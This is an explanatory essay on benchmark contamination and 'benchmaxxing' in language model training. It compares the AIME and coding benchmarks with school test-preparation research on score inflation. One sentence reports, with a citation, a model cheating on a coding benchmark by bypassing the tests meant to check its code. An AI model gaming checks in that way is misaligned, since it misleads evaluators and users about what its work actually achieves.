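# Where legitimate skill training ends and teaching to the benchmark begins

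## Benchmarks, training for them, and the question this raises

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, which AI researchers use to compare models. Most of these models are large language models, programs that write text or computer code. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell them as chatbots and programming assistants. Developers publish benchmark scores when they announce new models, and also use the scores internally to decide which of two training methods worked better.

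People care about a benchmark score because they take it as evidence about a wider range of tasks, the benchmark's domain. The problems themselves matter very little, since somebody already knows the answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and described each as a task and a metric that together stand for some broader phenomenon. In GSM8K, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, the metric is an exact match with the right answer, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The paper describes the problems in any such set as "effectively a sample from a much larger conceptual set". An opinion poll works the same way, since the pollster asks a thousand people in order to learn about millions. If a campaign got the list and canvassed only those thousand, its poll result would improve but it would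 gain few votes.

The sample is often rough even before anyone trains for it. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of the benchmarks took their problems only from datasets that happened to be at hand, and another 27.0% did so in part. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measures what its makers claim. Most benchmarks also have quirks that affect the score but aren't part of the skill, such as a fixed answer format or problems drawn from the same few sources.

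### A mathematics test and a coding test

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong US high-school students. According to its organizer, the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), it has 15 questions and lasts three hours, and every answer is an integer from 0 to 999. Students qualify by finishing in roughly the top 2.5% of one easier contest or the top 5% of another. There are two versions each year, AIME I and AIME II, which AI researchers usually combine into a set of 30 problems. A program grades the model by comparing its final integer with the official one, as *USA* (2026) describes for the 2025 edition. The program does not grade the reasoning, even when a good argument ends in a slip or a bad one reaches the right number.

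The AIME is a fair sample of contest problems with numerical answers but a thin sample of mathematics as a whole. Even the next round of the same competition consists of six problems that call for written proofs. Students sit the AIME without a calculator, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, and Bean and colleagues point out that a score on such problems would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. The test also has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. The three models whose AIME 2026 scores appear in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) differ by less than that, ranging from 97.1% to 99.2%. The best models are close to a perfect score, though researchers who publish their training methods still use the test as a benchmark.

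Coding benchmarks look more like a job. DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, has 113 tasks in five programming languages, drawn from 91 open-source projects according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. In each task, the model receives a repository (the complete code of a software project) and a short request. One request, quoted in *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, concerns a small programming language called ABS. The language already lets a programmer select part of a list by giving its start and end. The model has to add a third value, the step, so that a programmer can select, for example, every second item. The model works without internet access, reading files and changing code, until it declares the job finished. A checking program then tests the new feature. The model never sees these checks, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* page.

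Hidden checks can also reject correct solutions. SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark, consists of 500 real repair jobs from 12 Python projects, and its tests came with the original human repairs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests require a function named `get_annotation`, although the request never mentions that name. A programmer who solves the problem but calls the function something else fails. OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models had not consistently solved, and judged that 35.5% had tests that require details of this sort. A model that has picked up the expected names will score higher on these problems without being any better at programming. DeepSWE checks what the finished program does rather than its internal details, which ought to prevent most of these failures.

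### How developers train a model

Commercial developers keep most of their training data secret, so open projects give the clearest view of the training process. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) documents a pair of Swiss models whose data and training code anyone can download.

Training starts with pretraining. The model is given an enormous amount of text and repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. After each prediction, the training program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. The first generation of Apertus models were trained on 15 trillion tokens, and the new versions on another two to four trillion tokens of text, images and audio. Nobody can read that much material, and it can easily include old exam papers with their solutions.

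The next stage is fine-tuning on worked solutions, where the model learns from requests paired with good responses to produce similar ones. The Apertus mixture contains 3.7 million text examples, about a quarter of them mathematics and reasoning and a fifth code and tool use. For much of the mathematics, Xu and colleagues first let a preliminary model try each problem eight times. If it succeeded at least once, they kept the problem without written-out reasoning. If it failed all eight times, they attached a full chain of reasoning from another model, with a verified answer. In a 400,000-problem portion of their largest mathematics source, the preliminary model solved only 11.9% of the problems even once.

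The third stage is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem without a solution to copy, a program checks the answer, and the attempt earns a reward of 1 if the answer passes and 0 if not. The method came to wide attention in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published a paper on its R1 model. According to *The State Of LLMs 2025*, that paper showed that reinforcement learning can develop reasoning-like behavior.

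In a common version of the method, the model makes several attempts at the same problem and the training program compares them. Suppose the check accepts two attempts out of eight. The average reward is 0.25, so each accepted attempt is 0.75 above the average and each rejected one is 0.25 below it. The training program then changes the parameters in proportion to these differences, making the steps in accepted attempts more probable and those in rejected attempts less probable. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026) describes a training run that uses eight attempts per problem and, for this reason, drops problems the model already solves every time. The smaller Apertus model went through about a million attempts in this stage. Later stages adjust the model's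 manners and values and have little to do with contest problems.

### Why the same problems turn up on both sides

This third stage depends on the checking program. If it accepts wrong answers, the model learns to give wrong answers. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the developers of that coding model used only problems with an unambiguous automatic check, so that they would not have to train a second model as the judge, whose errors could overwhelm the training signal. Contest problems have such a check, unlike business plans or historical essays. The answer is either a number that the organizers published years ago or a program that must pass a list of test cases. Contests have also produced such problems for decades, at every level of difficulty. Of the 349,300 problems and prompts that Xu and colleagues used for reinforcement learning, 100,000 are mathematics problems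 with known answers and 37,200 come from competitive programming collections.

People who build benchmarks also want problems with easily checked answers, because they too need to grade thousands of answers cheaply and without argument. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed use exact matching for at least part of the score. Some builders leave out problems that are harder to grade. The benchmark made from the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament of February 2026, for example, excludes problems that require proofs or constructions and keeps 33. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in his *2025 LLM Year in Review* that benchmarks are almost by construction environments with checkable answers, so they are immediately open to this kind of training.

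Training and testing can therefore converge without anybody planning to game a test. The run in *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* is typical. It trains on DAPO-Math-17k, a public collection of about 17,000 contest problems, and then measures the result on the AIME exams of 2024, 2025 and 2026 and two similar tests. Sometimes the same problems appear in both training and testing. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) reports that 53 of 135 AIME problems from 2022 to 2026 were also among DAPO's training problems. After the researchers removed these and two more used for validation, only six of the 60 problems from 2022 and 2023 remained, though nearly all the later ones did. Xu and colleagues left the first problem of AIME 2026 out of one experiment because it also appears in DAPO-Math-17k. This overlap is odd, since the collection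 dates from 2025. Presumably the contest's writers arrived at a problem that was already in circulation, in which case even a new exam may contain old problems.

### Benchmarking, benchmaxxing and leakage

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), a paper from November, separates three ways in which training can relate to a test. The table restates its definitions.

| | Ordinary benchmarking | Benchmaxxing | Test-set leakage |
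|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | The developer tests the model on problems kept out of training | The developer aims training at a particular benchmark | The benchmark's own problems, answers or hidden tests enter the training data |
| Test problems in training | No | No, but similar ones | Yes |
| Typical evidence | The score holds up on fresh or altered problems | The score is high but falls on fresh or altered problems | The model writes out test problems that were nowhere in its input |

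Test-set leakage, which the paper calls benchleaking and others call contamination, is the easiest of these to judge. OpenAI compares it to giving students the problems and solutions before the exam. It can happen by accident, because benchmarks and their answers circulate on the web. It can also be extensive, and the November paper reports that one model could reproduce nearly all of a popular coding test from memory. Whether or not the leak was deliberate, a score on leaked problems is poor evidence of how well a model would do on other problems.

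Benchmaxxing is harder to pin down. The paper lists some of the methods: making up problems similar to those in the benchmark, tuning the model to the required answer format, guessing what the grader rewards. Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues, in *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence*, use the word more narrowly, for training on artificial data that lies close to a benchmark without containing its test problems. In everyday use it is an accusation. Heiner (2026), in *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?*, describes users who try a new model with impressive scores, find that it disappoints them, and conclude that the developer trained for the benchmark at the expense of what they care about. These usages do not quite agree. Heiner's depends on how the model turns out for its users, the other two on what the developer did, and a developer might well aim at a benchmark and end up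 with a better product. (A broader term, training on the test task, covers any use of knowledge about the kind of task in the test when choosing training data.)

All three categories concern what went into a model before the test, which distinguishes them from cheating during the test. Ehud Reiter's *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* (2025) gives an example of such cheating, in which a model bypasses the tests meant to check its code.

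The hardest boundary to draw is between the first two columns of the table. In both, the test problems stay out of training. The paper describes the training data in benchmaxxing as coming from the same distribution as the test, but the same could reasonably be said of training on DAPO-Math-17k and testing on the AIME, which researchers do openly and few would call misconduct. This uncertainty makes a rising score hard to interpret. *AI in 2025*, an essay on that year's progress, calls the apparent improvement "an unknown mixture" of real gains in general capability, hidden contamination, benchmaxxing and other things.

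Imagine two developers who start with identical models. One collects 17,000 contest problems from many countries and decades and runs reinforcement learning on them. The problems cover algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics, and their answers may be fractions, formulas or very large numbers. The other developer studies past AIME exams and has a language model write 17,000 imitations to train on, each with an integer answer from 0 to 999, arithmetic that works out neatly by hand, and the AIME's usual mix of topics and phrasing. Both then test their models on an AIME exam released after training ended, and both scores rise from 60% to 80%. Both developers checked their training data and found no problems from that exam. How much mathematics did each model learn, and did the second developer do anything wrong?

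## What exam preparation in schools shows, and where the comparison with models fails

Schoolteachers have long been in the position of those two developers. In 1951 E. F. Lindquist, an early designer of standardized school tests, warned that a widely used test would gradually become a worse indicator of what students know. He reasoned that because schools reward high scores, teachers would come to teach what the test measures and neglect the rest. Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, quotes this warning and complains that test makers did little about it. Education researchers have since proposed several ways to tell good preparation from bad, and in a few places they have measured how much of a rise in scores remains when students take a different test.

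### Sorting good preparation from bad

In ASCD's *Teaching to the Test?* (2001), an article for schoolteachers, James Popham, an education researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, draws a simple distinction between item-teaching and curriculum-teaching. Item-teaching means building lessons around a test's own questions or close copies of them. If a test has a question about Gloria, who has 14 pears and eats 3, a teacher who knows this has the class practice on Joe, who has 14 bananas and eats 3. Curriculum-teaching aims at the knowledge behind the questions, in this case subtraction. After item-teaching, the test no longer works as a sample of what students know. A class that has drilled the 25 words on a vocabulary test may know few of the 500 words those 25 represent.

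Popham admits that nobody can recognize item-teaching from the scores. He imagines a teacher whose results rise from the 45th percentile to the 83rd after weekly drills on copied questions. But scores can also jump for legitimate reasons, for example at a school where many students were still learning English the year before and could not read the questions. The same problem arises with the two developers, whose scores both rose from 60% to 80%.

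Most of what teachers do before an exam doesn't fit into two categories. Daniel Koretz, an education researcher at Harvard, and his colleagues distinguish seven kinds of preparation. Teachers can spend more time on a subject, work harder, or find better ways to teach it, all of which normally produce real learning. They can also cheat, for example by changing wrong answers on students' answer sheets. Reallocation, alignment and coaching fall in between and are harder to judge.

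A teacher reallocates by moving time toward the topics that a test covers. New York's eighth-grade mathematics curriculum once included working out the angles where a line crosses two parallel lines, and understanding that the same numerical information can appear as arithmetic, algebra or a graph. Koretz reports that in the first four years of the state's testing program, the angles came up six times and the other topic never did. A teacher who noticed could drop the second topic and spend the time on angles. The students would get better at angles, but their total score would overstate their knowledge of mathematics, because readers would assume it covered both topics.

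Alignment is similar, but it is official policy. A school system rewrites its curriculum to match a test, or writes both from one list of standards. Koretz (2005), in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores*, argues that alignment is not enough to prevent inflated scores. Both of New York's topics were on the official list, but the test still covered only one of them.

Coaching concentrates on incidental features of the questions. One preparation book for the Massachusetts tests advised students to memorize the most common whole-number side lengths of right triangles, such as 3, 4 and 5, which test writers like because they keep the arithmetic simple. A student who has memorized them can supply the missing side without knowing the Pythagorean theorem, so even a correct answer to that one question is misleading about what the student knows. AIME problems also use arithmetic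 that is manageable by hand, which allows similar shortcuts.

In 1982 Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, described three ways that preparation can raise a test score. It can improve the ability being tested. It can remove an unrelated obstacle, such as confusing instructions or nerves, so that a score that was too low becomes accurate. Or it can teach tricks that raise the score without improving the ability. Koretz agrees about the second, and says that coaching can be desirable when a test's format is very unusual.

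The second is easily confused with the third. In the late 1970s, for example, the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE), an American test for applicants to postgraduate study, added an analytical reasoning section with several unfamiliar kinds of question. Researchers at the Educational Testing Service mailed practice materials to a random sample of candidates and compared their scores with those of a similar sample who received nothing. About four hours of self-study raised scores by some 53 points on a scale from 200 to 800. Part of that gain was probably a correction rather than inflation, because a later analysis of ten groups found that the more time a group had spent on the materials, the more closely its scores tracked university grades. The exam's board was cautious and removed the two most coachable kinds of question.

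### Past papers

Almost everyone who prepares for a serious exam works through old papers. This is item-teaching if the next exam repeats the old questions with only details changed, such as bananas in place of pears, because the student has then been drilling close copies. If the next exam tests the same knowledge in ways the student has not met, the old papers were legitimate practice.

Koretz's categories further divide practice with old papers. A student who gets stuck on an old geometry problem and goes back to learn the theorem is doing more mathematics. If she tallies the topics in ten old papers and skips whatever never comes up, she is reallocating, and if she learns which phrases give away the right option, she is coaching herself. In Messick's terms, the first paper or two mostly removes unfamiliarity. After that, practice builds ability or teaches tricks, in proportions that depend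 on how repetitive the exam is.

Some exams are very repetitive. One New York standard required seventh-graders to compare numbers in scientific notation, such as 3.2 × 10⁵. The state tested it with five questions in four years, and in four of them students had to pick the largest of four such numbers. Koretz explains that students can answer these by choosing the number with the largest exponent or, if two are tied, the one with the larger number in front. A student who knows only this rule doesn't need to understand exponents, but she would not know how to work out how many times larger one number is than another. Koretz and two colleagues also found that over three years, New York's eighth-grade mathematics test covered only 58% of the state's standards, while the Massachusetts test for the same grade covered 90%.

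Test makers have good reasons to reuse similar questions. Adapting an old question costs less than writing a new one, similar questions make scores comparable from year to year, and parents and teachers protest when an exam surprises them. The economist Eric Hanushek has suggested instead writing a bank of questions so large and so representative of the subject that the authorities could publish it in advance. Preparing students for that test would then mean teaching them the subject.

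In 1984, James Kulik and colleagues combined 40 studies of practice tests. Students who practiced on the identical test gained 0.42 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread), while those who practiced on a different version gained 0.23. Nearly half of the larger gain therefore seems to come from having seen the same questions before. The remaining 0.23 could come from familiarity, learning or both.

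The second developer from the AIME example produced, in effect, more than a thousand practice papers. By Popham's standard, this was wrong only to the extent that the real exam consists of variations on earlier exams. The AIME's format is completely predictable and its mix of topics is fairly predictable, but its writers try to make each problem new. Most of what the imitations teach is probably mathematics, though a narrower range of it than the first developer's collection would.

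### A district that changed its test

The best-known measurement of score inflation comes from a large, poor urban district in the United States that the researchers agreed not to name. Until the spring of 1986, its third-graders took a commercial multiple-choice test, Test C. The district then switched to a competing product, Test B. It published every school's results, and the schools felt pressure to raise them. For *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (1991), Koretz, Linn and colleagues gave Test C to 840 students in 36 schools in 1990. If the Test B scores reflected what children knew about mathematics rather than what they knew about that test, the Test C results should have been similar.

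The scores are in grade equivalents, where 3.7 is the level of an average American child seven months into third grade. In mathematics, the median school in the sample scored 4.25 on Test C in 1986. The switch to Test B lowered this to 3.7, partly because Test B compared the children with a more recent and stronger national sample. By 1990 the Test B score had risen to 4.3, so the district appeared from the published results to have recovered. On Test C, however, the median school now scored 3.83, about four months lower than in 1986. Compared with an up-to-date national sample, this was equivalent to 3.7, six months below the Test B result.

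Koretz and colleagues also compared the two tests student by student. In a separate check, they gave about 135 students a parallel form of Test B, a different set of questions built to the same plan. The table shows the national percentile of the middle student in each group.

| Subject | Test B | Test C, same students | Test B, second group | Parallel form of Test B, second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
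| Mathematics | 67 | 51 | 78 | 78 |
| Vocabulary | 48 | 35 | 61 | 63 |
| Reading | 42 | 38 | 57 | 55 |

Children did just as well on the parallel form, which had no consequences, as on the official test, which suggests that they were still trying hard. The result also makes it unlikely that teachers had simply drilled the questions on the official paper, since the parallel form had different ones. The check was small, and the researchers concede that a little extra practice could have hidden a small loss of effort. Still, it suggests that scores were inflated because what the children had learned helped them on any version of Test B, including one they had never seen, but much less on another publisher's test of the same subject.

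For a further comparison, the researchers wrote a test that kept to the content of Test B but used open-ended questions and multiple-choice questions with more than one right answer. Because such questions are harder, the researchers first calibrated the new test in two other districts. Children in the secretive district still scored 15 percentile points lower on it than on Test B in mathematics, and 7 points lower in reading.

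This evidence comes from one grade in one district, and the reading results are uneven. The researchers also said they expected to find score inflation. Still, the parallel form is relevant to AI benchmarks, because next year's AIME is a parallel form of this year's. A model that does well on an exam written after its training ended, as both developers' models did, has probably not memorized the answers, but it may have become good at the AIME in particular, as these children had become good at Test B.

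### State tests and admissions tests

In the early 1990s, Kentucky began to reward and punish schools according to their scores on a new state test. By law, the test had to follow the same outline as the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal survey that tests samples of students and puts no pressure on individual schools. After two years, fourth-grade reading scores had risen by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test and not at all on NAEP. After three years, the gains in mathematics were roughly four times as large on the state test as on NAEP. Kentucky's test relied mainly on written answers and practical tasks, so multiple-choice tricks cannot explain the gaps. Koretz adds that such gaps are common among the states but do not occur everywhere.

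In 2014, Jennifer Jennings and Jonathan Bearak examined question-by-question test results in three states and found that students did better on skills that earlier tests had weighted heavily. This is what one would expect if teachers had studied the old tests and adjusted their lessons to match. The evidence is only suggestive, since test makers may favor the same skills that any sensible teacher would emphasize.

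Experiments on test preparation show more modest effects. *The Impact of Test Preparation on Performance of Large-Scale Educational Tests* (Hao, Baird and colleagues, 2025) combined 28 studies that compared prepared students with a control group. On average, preparation raised scores by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the unprepared group to about its 60th percentile, though results varied widely between studies. Programs that taught the test's subject matter without drilling raised scores by 0.33 standard deviations, and programs that drilled its exact content and format raised them by 0.32, so the scores alone could not show which kind of program students had taken.

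Only four of the studies checked whether prepared students also did better on another test of the same subject, for instance by giving an Oxford placement test to students who had taken a course for IELTS, a different English exam. The average gain on the other test was 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero. With so few studies, the data are also compatible with a true gain of 0.2, so they are weak evidence that preparation fails to transfer.

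Hao and colleagues were surprised to find no clear additional benefit from practice tests or sample questions. They suspect that such practice helps most when the real test repeats the same questions, which rarely happens in serious exams. Programs that taught test-taking skills, such as how to eliminate wrong options, had significantly larger effects than those that didn't.

The SAT, the American university admissions test, supports an industry of tutors. Betsy Becker's 1990 review estimated that coaching raised scores by 0.09 standard deviations on the verbal part and 0.16 on mathematics. *Are Large Admissions Test Coaching Effects Widespread?* (2023) tracks 120,384 students who took the SAT or its practice version, the PSAT, in each of the last four years of school. The researchers reasoned that few families pay for coaching before the early PSATs because little depends on them. If coaching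 were very effective and rich families bought a lot of it, their children should improve unusually fast before the SAT. On the whole, improvement was similar in the early and late periods, and only 3.4% of students from well-off families gained more than expected, against 1.1% of those from poor ones.

The College Board, which owns the SAT, paid for this study, and the researchers used family background and timing to infer who had been coached. Still, their result is consistent with the earlier ones. Scores on a third-grade test in one district inflated by half a school year, while tutors barely raise SAT scores. Part of the difference may be time, since a teacher has years to adapt and a tutor has weeks. Another part is that SAT studies compare coached students with uncoached ones, who have usually worked through free practice papers, so the studies can't detect inflation that both groups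 share. A small coaching effect shows that buying extra preparation does little, but it doesn't show how much preparation in general has raised everyone's score.

### Was the cause cheating?

Richard Phelps, in *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, thinks researchers have blamed teaching to the test for inflated scores that lax security and dishonesty explain. His title refers to a fictional town where all the children are above average. In 1987 John Cannell, a doctor in West Virginia, found that every American state using commercial school tests claimed to be above the national average. Schools bought these tests and gave them without outside supervision. Teachers could look at the questions in advance, and districts could reuse the same form year after year and even score the tests themselves.

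For comparison, Phelps, in *Teaching to the test*, points to the SAT, the ACT, and professional licensing exams. People's futures depend on these exams, outsiders administer them under tight security, and according to Phelps their scores have not inflated. If pressure to teach to the test caused inflation, these exams should be the worst affected.

Phelps's own figures for the states give less support to his claim that lax test security inflates scores. He took the amount by which each state exceeded the national average on Cannell's tests and corrected it for the state's performance on NAEP. The remaining excess was 10.6 percentage points in states with lax security, 9.7 in those with moderate security and 8.9 in those with tight security. The order fits his claim, but the differences are small, and the figures for moderate and tight security rest on only five and six states respectively.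 When he put security into a statistical model with three other factors, it did not predict inflation. Phelps fairly replies that this is a poor test, because a state answering Cannell's survey could describe its security for one exam while inflation occurred on another.

Phelps also objects that the 1991 researchers never explained what was at stake for the schools, and that nobody can repeat their study because the tests and the district are anonymous. His main question is why two publishers' tests should give the same result, when they may cover different topics and the curriculum may have changed in four years. These complaints are reasonable, and Koretz has since acknowledged that the teachers felt pressure without facing formal penalties. The objection about topics applies to the comparison with Test C. It applies much less to the test the researchers wrote themselves, which was limited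 to the content of Test B, and the children still did worse on that test. The results on the parallel form are evidence against leaked questions as the explanation.

New York's tests are another difficulty for Phelps. In the years that Koretz examined, the state published every question after using it once, so teachers had no secret, reusable questions to coach from. But the new questions still resembled the old ones, and keeping a paper secure until the morning of the exam does not prevent that. The secure exams that Phelps admires also change their questions regularly, so their record cannot show whether secrecy or new questions protected them. Leaks and predictability are probably both real causes, in proportions that vary by test, and secure storage prevents only leaks.

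### What carries over to models

The method of the 1991 study applies directly to models. Evaluators can check whether a gain is real by giving a different test of the same domain and seeing how much of the gain remains. The categories also apply. Developers reallocate when they fill the training data with contest algebra because benchmarks contain it, and they coach when they train a model on a benchmark's answer format. As with the GRE, some of that coaching makes the score more accurate, because a model that solves a problem but gives the answer in a form the checking program rejects gets too low a score.

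Popham argues that when a test's description is too vague for teachers to tell what knowledge it represents, they fall back on its questions because they have nothing else to aim at. A developer who wants a better "reasoning" score is in much the same situation.

The comparison is less reliable for the amount of practice. Students have limited time, which protects the exam. Phelps cites reviews of SAT coaching in which doubling the effort did not double the gain, and a very large gain would have required close to full-time schooling. A student with that much time could learn the subject instead. Models have no such limit. The AIME allows 12 minutes per problem. At that pace, a student would need 3,400 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work, to attempt each of the second developer's 17,000 imitations once. The smaller Apertus model made about a million attempts during reinforcement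 learning, which would take a student a century.

The large amount of practice a model gets can have opposite effects. The model can learn a separate trick for every kind of question in a repetitive exam, which no child would have the patience to do. But a developer can also have it practice nearly all of a domain, which is similar to using Hanushek's question bank. We can't infer anything about either case from evidence that a few weeks of coaching hardly raises SAT scores.

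Students and models also differ in what they remember. Students forget, and American children lose about a month of progress over the summer vacation alone, according to a review that Phelps cites. Some weeks after working through an old exam paper, a student is more likely to remember a method than the exact wording. A model can also retain the wording, as with the leaked coding test. A teacher generally knows whether the class has seen the exam, but a model's developer may not know that the test was in the training data.

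Reusing fixed tests makes this worse. The SAT changes its questions, and the AIME is new every year. Many AI benchmarks stay the same for years, with their problems on the web, and developers run them on their own models and announce the results. In these respects they are much more like the tests Cannell investigated than a university entrance exam. Phelps's explanation, lax security, therefore fits AI better than it fits the schools he had in mind. It didn't fully explain what happened in that third grade, but it is the first thing to suspect when a developer administers a public benchmark. Having outsiders administer tests with unpublished problems would help, but it wouldn't make the tests less predictable.

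The last difference is that an exam score is better evidence of untested abilities in a student than in a model. A teenager who does well on the AIME can almost certainly also read a long set of instructions, remember what she was doing an hour ago and notice when a question makes no sense. Nobody tests her for this, because these abilities tend to go together in people, and long experience with exam results and later careers has shown roughly how closely. With models, somebody has to measure each of these links, and the measurements may go out of date when training methods change, since a developer can greatly improve one ability without changing the others. Lindquist warned about this kind of correlation, which weakens once people start working to raise the score.

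### Two student programmers

Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, illustrated the difference with two students in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. One student wants to be the best competitive programmer and practices for 10,000 hours, working through all the problems and memorizing every technique. The other finds the contests interesting, practices for perhaps 100 hours and also does very well. Patel thought the second student would have the better career, and Sutskever agreed. He said models are like the first student, but more so, because developers gather every contest problem and then generate variations. He offered this as an explanation for why models can do so well on difficult tests and still handle ordinary programming badly, for example by fixing one bug in a way that brings back another.

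The thought experiment about the two students does not quite show that practice is bad for anyone. We expect more of the second student because reaching that level in 100 hours takes unusual talent, and talent will help with other work. The first student may be just as talented, but after 10,000 hours of practice we can no longer tell. If the second student practiced for another 9,900 hours, she would presumably become a somewhat better programmer, and the main harm would be losing time she could have spent learning other things. The comparison therefore supports the conclusion that the more practice went into a score, the less we can infer from it about work that nobody practiced for. It does not show whether heavy contest training also makes a model worse at other things.

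François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, had made the argument more systematically in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He separates skill at a task from intelligence, which he defines as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it had. With enough training data or hand-coded knowledge, he argues, developers can raise skill at any one task to almost any level without making the system better at learning anything else. Chess is the standard example. People used to regard it as a mark of intelligence because humans need general abilities to get good at it. Engineers then built machines that beat the world champion and could do nothing else.

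On this view, a score means little unless we know what training produced it. If two models both reach 80% on the AIME, one after a thousand practice problems and the other after a million, they have equal skill, but the first is much more intelligent. The two developers both used 17,000 problems, but under Chollet's definition, intelligence also depends on how far a system can go beyond what it practiced. The first developer's model practiced on a varied collection of problems and the second's on imitations of the AIME, so if their scores are equal, the first model is more intelligent by this definition.

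### Useful however acquired

Many developers, and many of their customers, would answer that they want work done and are not trying to build something intelligent in Chollet's sense. Most patients would rather have a surgeon who has performed an operation a thousand times than one who picked it up in a week. If a model repairs a program correctly, the program's owner has no reason to care whether the model needed ten examples or ten million. The amount of practice also matters less with models, because a developer pays for the training once and can then run as many copies as customers want, whereas a student who spends 10,000 hours on contest problems has trained only one programmer.

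I think this reply, as far as it goes, is correct, and Chollet's argument does not contradict it.

It holds wherever the tasks a model practiced are the tasks people want done. Benchmarks like DeepSWE come fairly close to this, because companies pay to have features added to existing programs. A developer who trained a model on thousands of varied jobs of that sort would be preparing it for both the benchmark and customers' work.

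Contest mathematics is different because nobody needs the answers. A high score is worth having only if the training also improved something else or the score indicates some other ability. Learning the AIME's answer format has no use outside the exam, however the model learned it.

Training models directly on paid work might succeed for jobs that are common and easy to check. A defender of practice could argue that developers will eventually do this for every kind of paid work, so that it will hardly matter how well models cope with unfamiliar tasks. That is less promising for work that is rare, changes from year to year, or takes months to judge, because developers cannot collect thousands of examples with reliable answers. For such work a model has to rely on what it learned elsewhere, so the value of contest training depends on how much of it carries over.

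## Proposed definitions of the line and the cases that break them

Measuring how much carries over takes time, and people usually accuse or defend a developer long before anyone has done it. They also disagree about what counts as wrongdoing. Some object only if test problems got into the training data. Others object to practice on similar problems, aiming at the score, teaching a model tricks, gains that vanish outside the benchmark, or misleading announcements. Nobody disputes that the developer trained on 17,000 imitations of the AIME, but doing so was wrong only on some of these views.

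### No test problems in training

The most familiar definition, which could be called the source rule, is that training is legitimate if and only if the training data contains none of the benchmark's test problems or answers. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea when it defines overlap as the extent to which test data appears in the training data.

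The rule against training on test problems is based on the purpose of a score, which is to predict how a model will do on problems it has not seen. A model that trained on the test problems can answer them from memory, which doesn't help with unseen ones, so its score can't support that prediction.

The *Hubble* experiment (2025) supports the premise about memory. Researchers planted test problems in the training text of some models and compared them with models trained without these problems. On three benchmarks, a single copy was enough to raise accuracy on the planted problems. Accuracy on other problems from the same benchmarks rose little or not at all, and on a fourth benchmark, WinoGrande, the models did worse on problems they had not seen. Zhang and colleagues cite a case from outside the laboratory, in which GPT-4 solved all ten programming-contest problems from before 2021 that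 someone tried, and none of the more recent ones.

The rule is also easy to apply for anyone who has the training data, because a program can search it for the test problems. Nobody needs to know what the developer wanted or what the model learned. Outsiders usually can't run the search, though. Zhang and colleagues looked at the leading models of 30 developers and found that only nine developers had published either their training data or adequate figures on its overlap with the test data.

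A developer can obey the rule and still defeat its purpose by rewording every test problem. *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) describes a similar case, in which models learn a benchmark's problems in translation. Methods that look for memorized text miss this because the model never memorized the English wording. A broader rule could count any rewording or translation as the same problem, but a developer could still change the numbers, so that the answer changes while the method doesn't, or take the central trick of a problem about triangles and build a problem about pentagons around it. These variants still teach the test items, and there is no natural point at which such copies become legitimate practice.

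In other cases the source rule, as stated, is too strict, because it treats a leak that doesn't give away the answer as being as bad as any other. OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) examines benchmarks that had a large measured overlap with GPT-3's training data but where the overlap had almost no effect on the score. Often the overlap was a false alarm, or the shared text did not give the answer away. The latter can easily happen with a reading test, since its passages may come from Wikipedia while its questions are new.

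Applied strictly, the rule would disqualify nearly every developer, because anyone who trains on trillions of tokens from the web can hardly avoid some overlap. A defender might compare it to a ban on bringing notes into an exam, which applies whether or not the notes helped, but students can leave their notes at home. Zhang and colleagues more realistically ask developers to report the amount of overlap, as statisticians report the uncertainty of an estimate. To decide how much overlap matters, readers then need to know something about its effects.

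### No problems of the tested kind

The distribution rule is stricter and treats training as legitimate only if the model has not practiced on the kind of problems the test contains. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022), a Stanford project that ran many language models through the same 42 sets of tasks, adopted this rule. HELM counted a model as contaminated if the model had trained on data from the test's distribution, "even though this training may be very intentional", and explains in a footnote that the concern was whether the results were valid, regardless of intent. It called the contamination strong if the model had seen a lot of such data and weak if the model had seen only a marginal fraction.

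The developers of the model T0++ said openly that they had fine-tuned it on a mixture of 55 datasets to find out whether practice on many tasks makes a model better at new ones. HELM lists T0++ as strongly contaminated on six of its tests, including one made of yes-or-no questions and one that asks whether a film review is positive.

HELM's reason was that its scores were meant to measure few-shot ability, or how well a model performs a task after seeing a few examples of it in the request. A model that has practiced on thousands of similar problems knows the task before it sees the examples, so its score is not evidence that it can learn the task from them. Comparing it with the score of a model that had to rely on the examples would be unfair. Chollet could accept this argument as it stands, since he also thinks a score means little until we know how much practice went into it.

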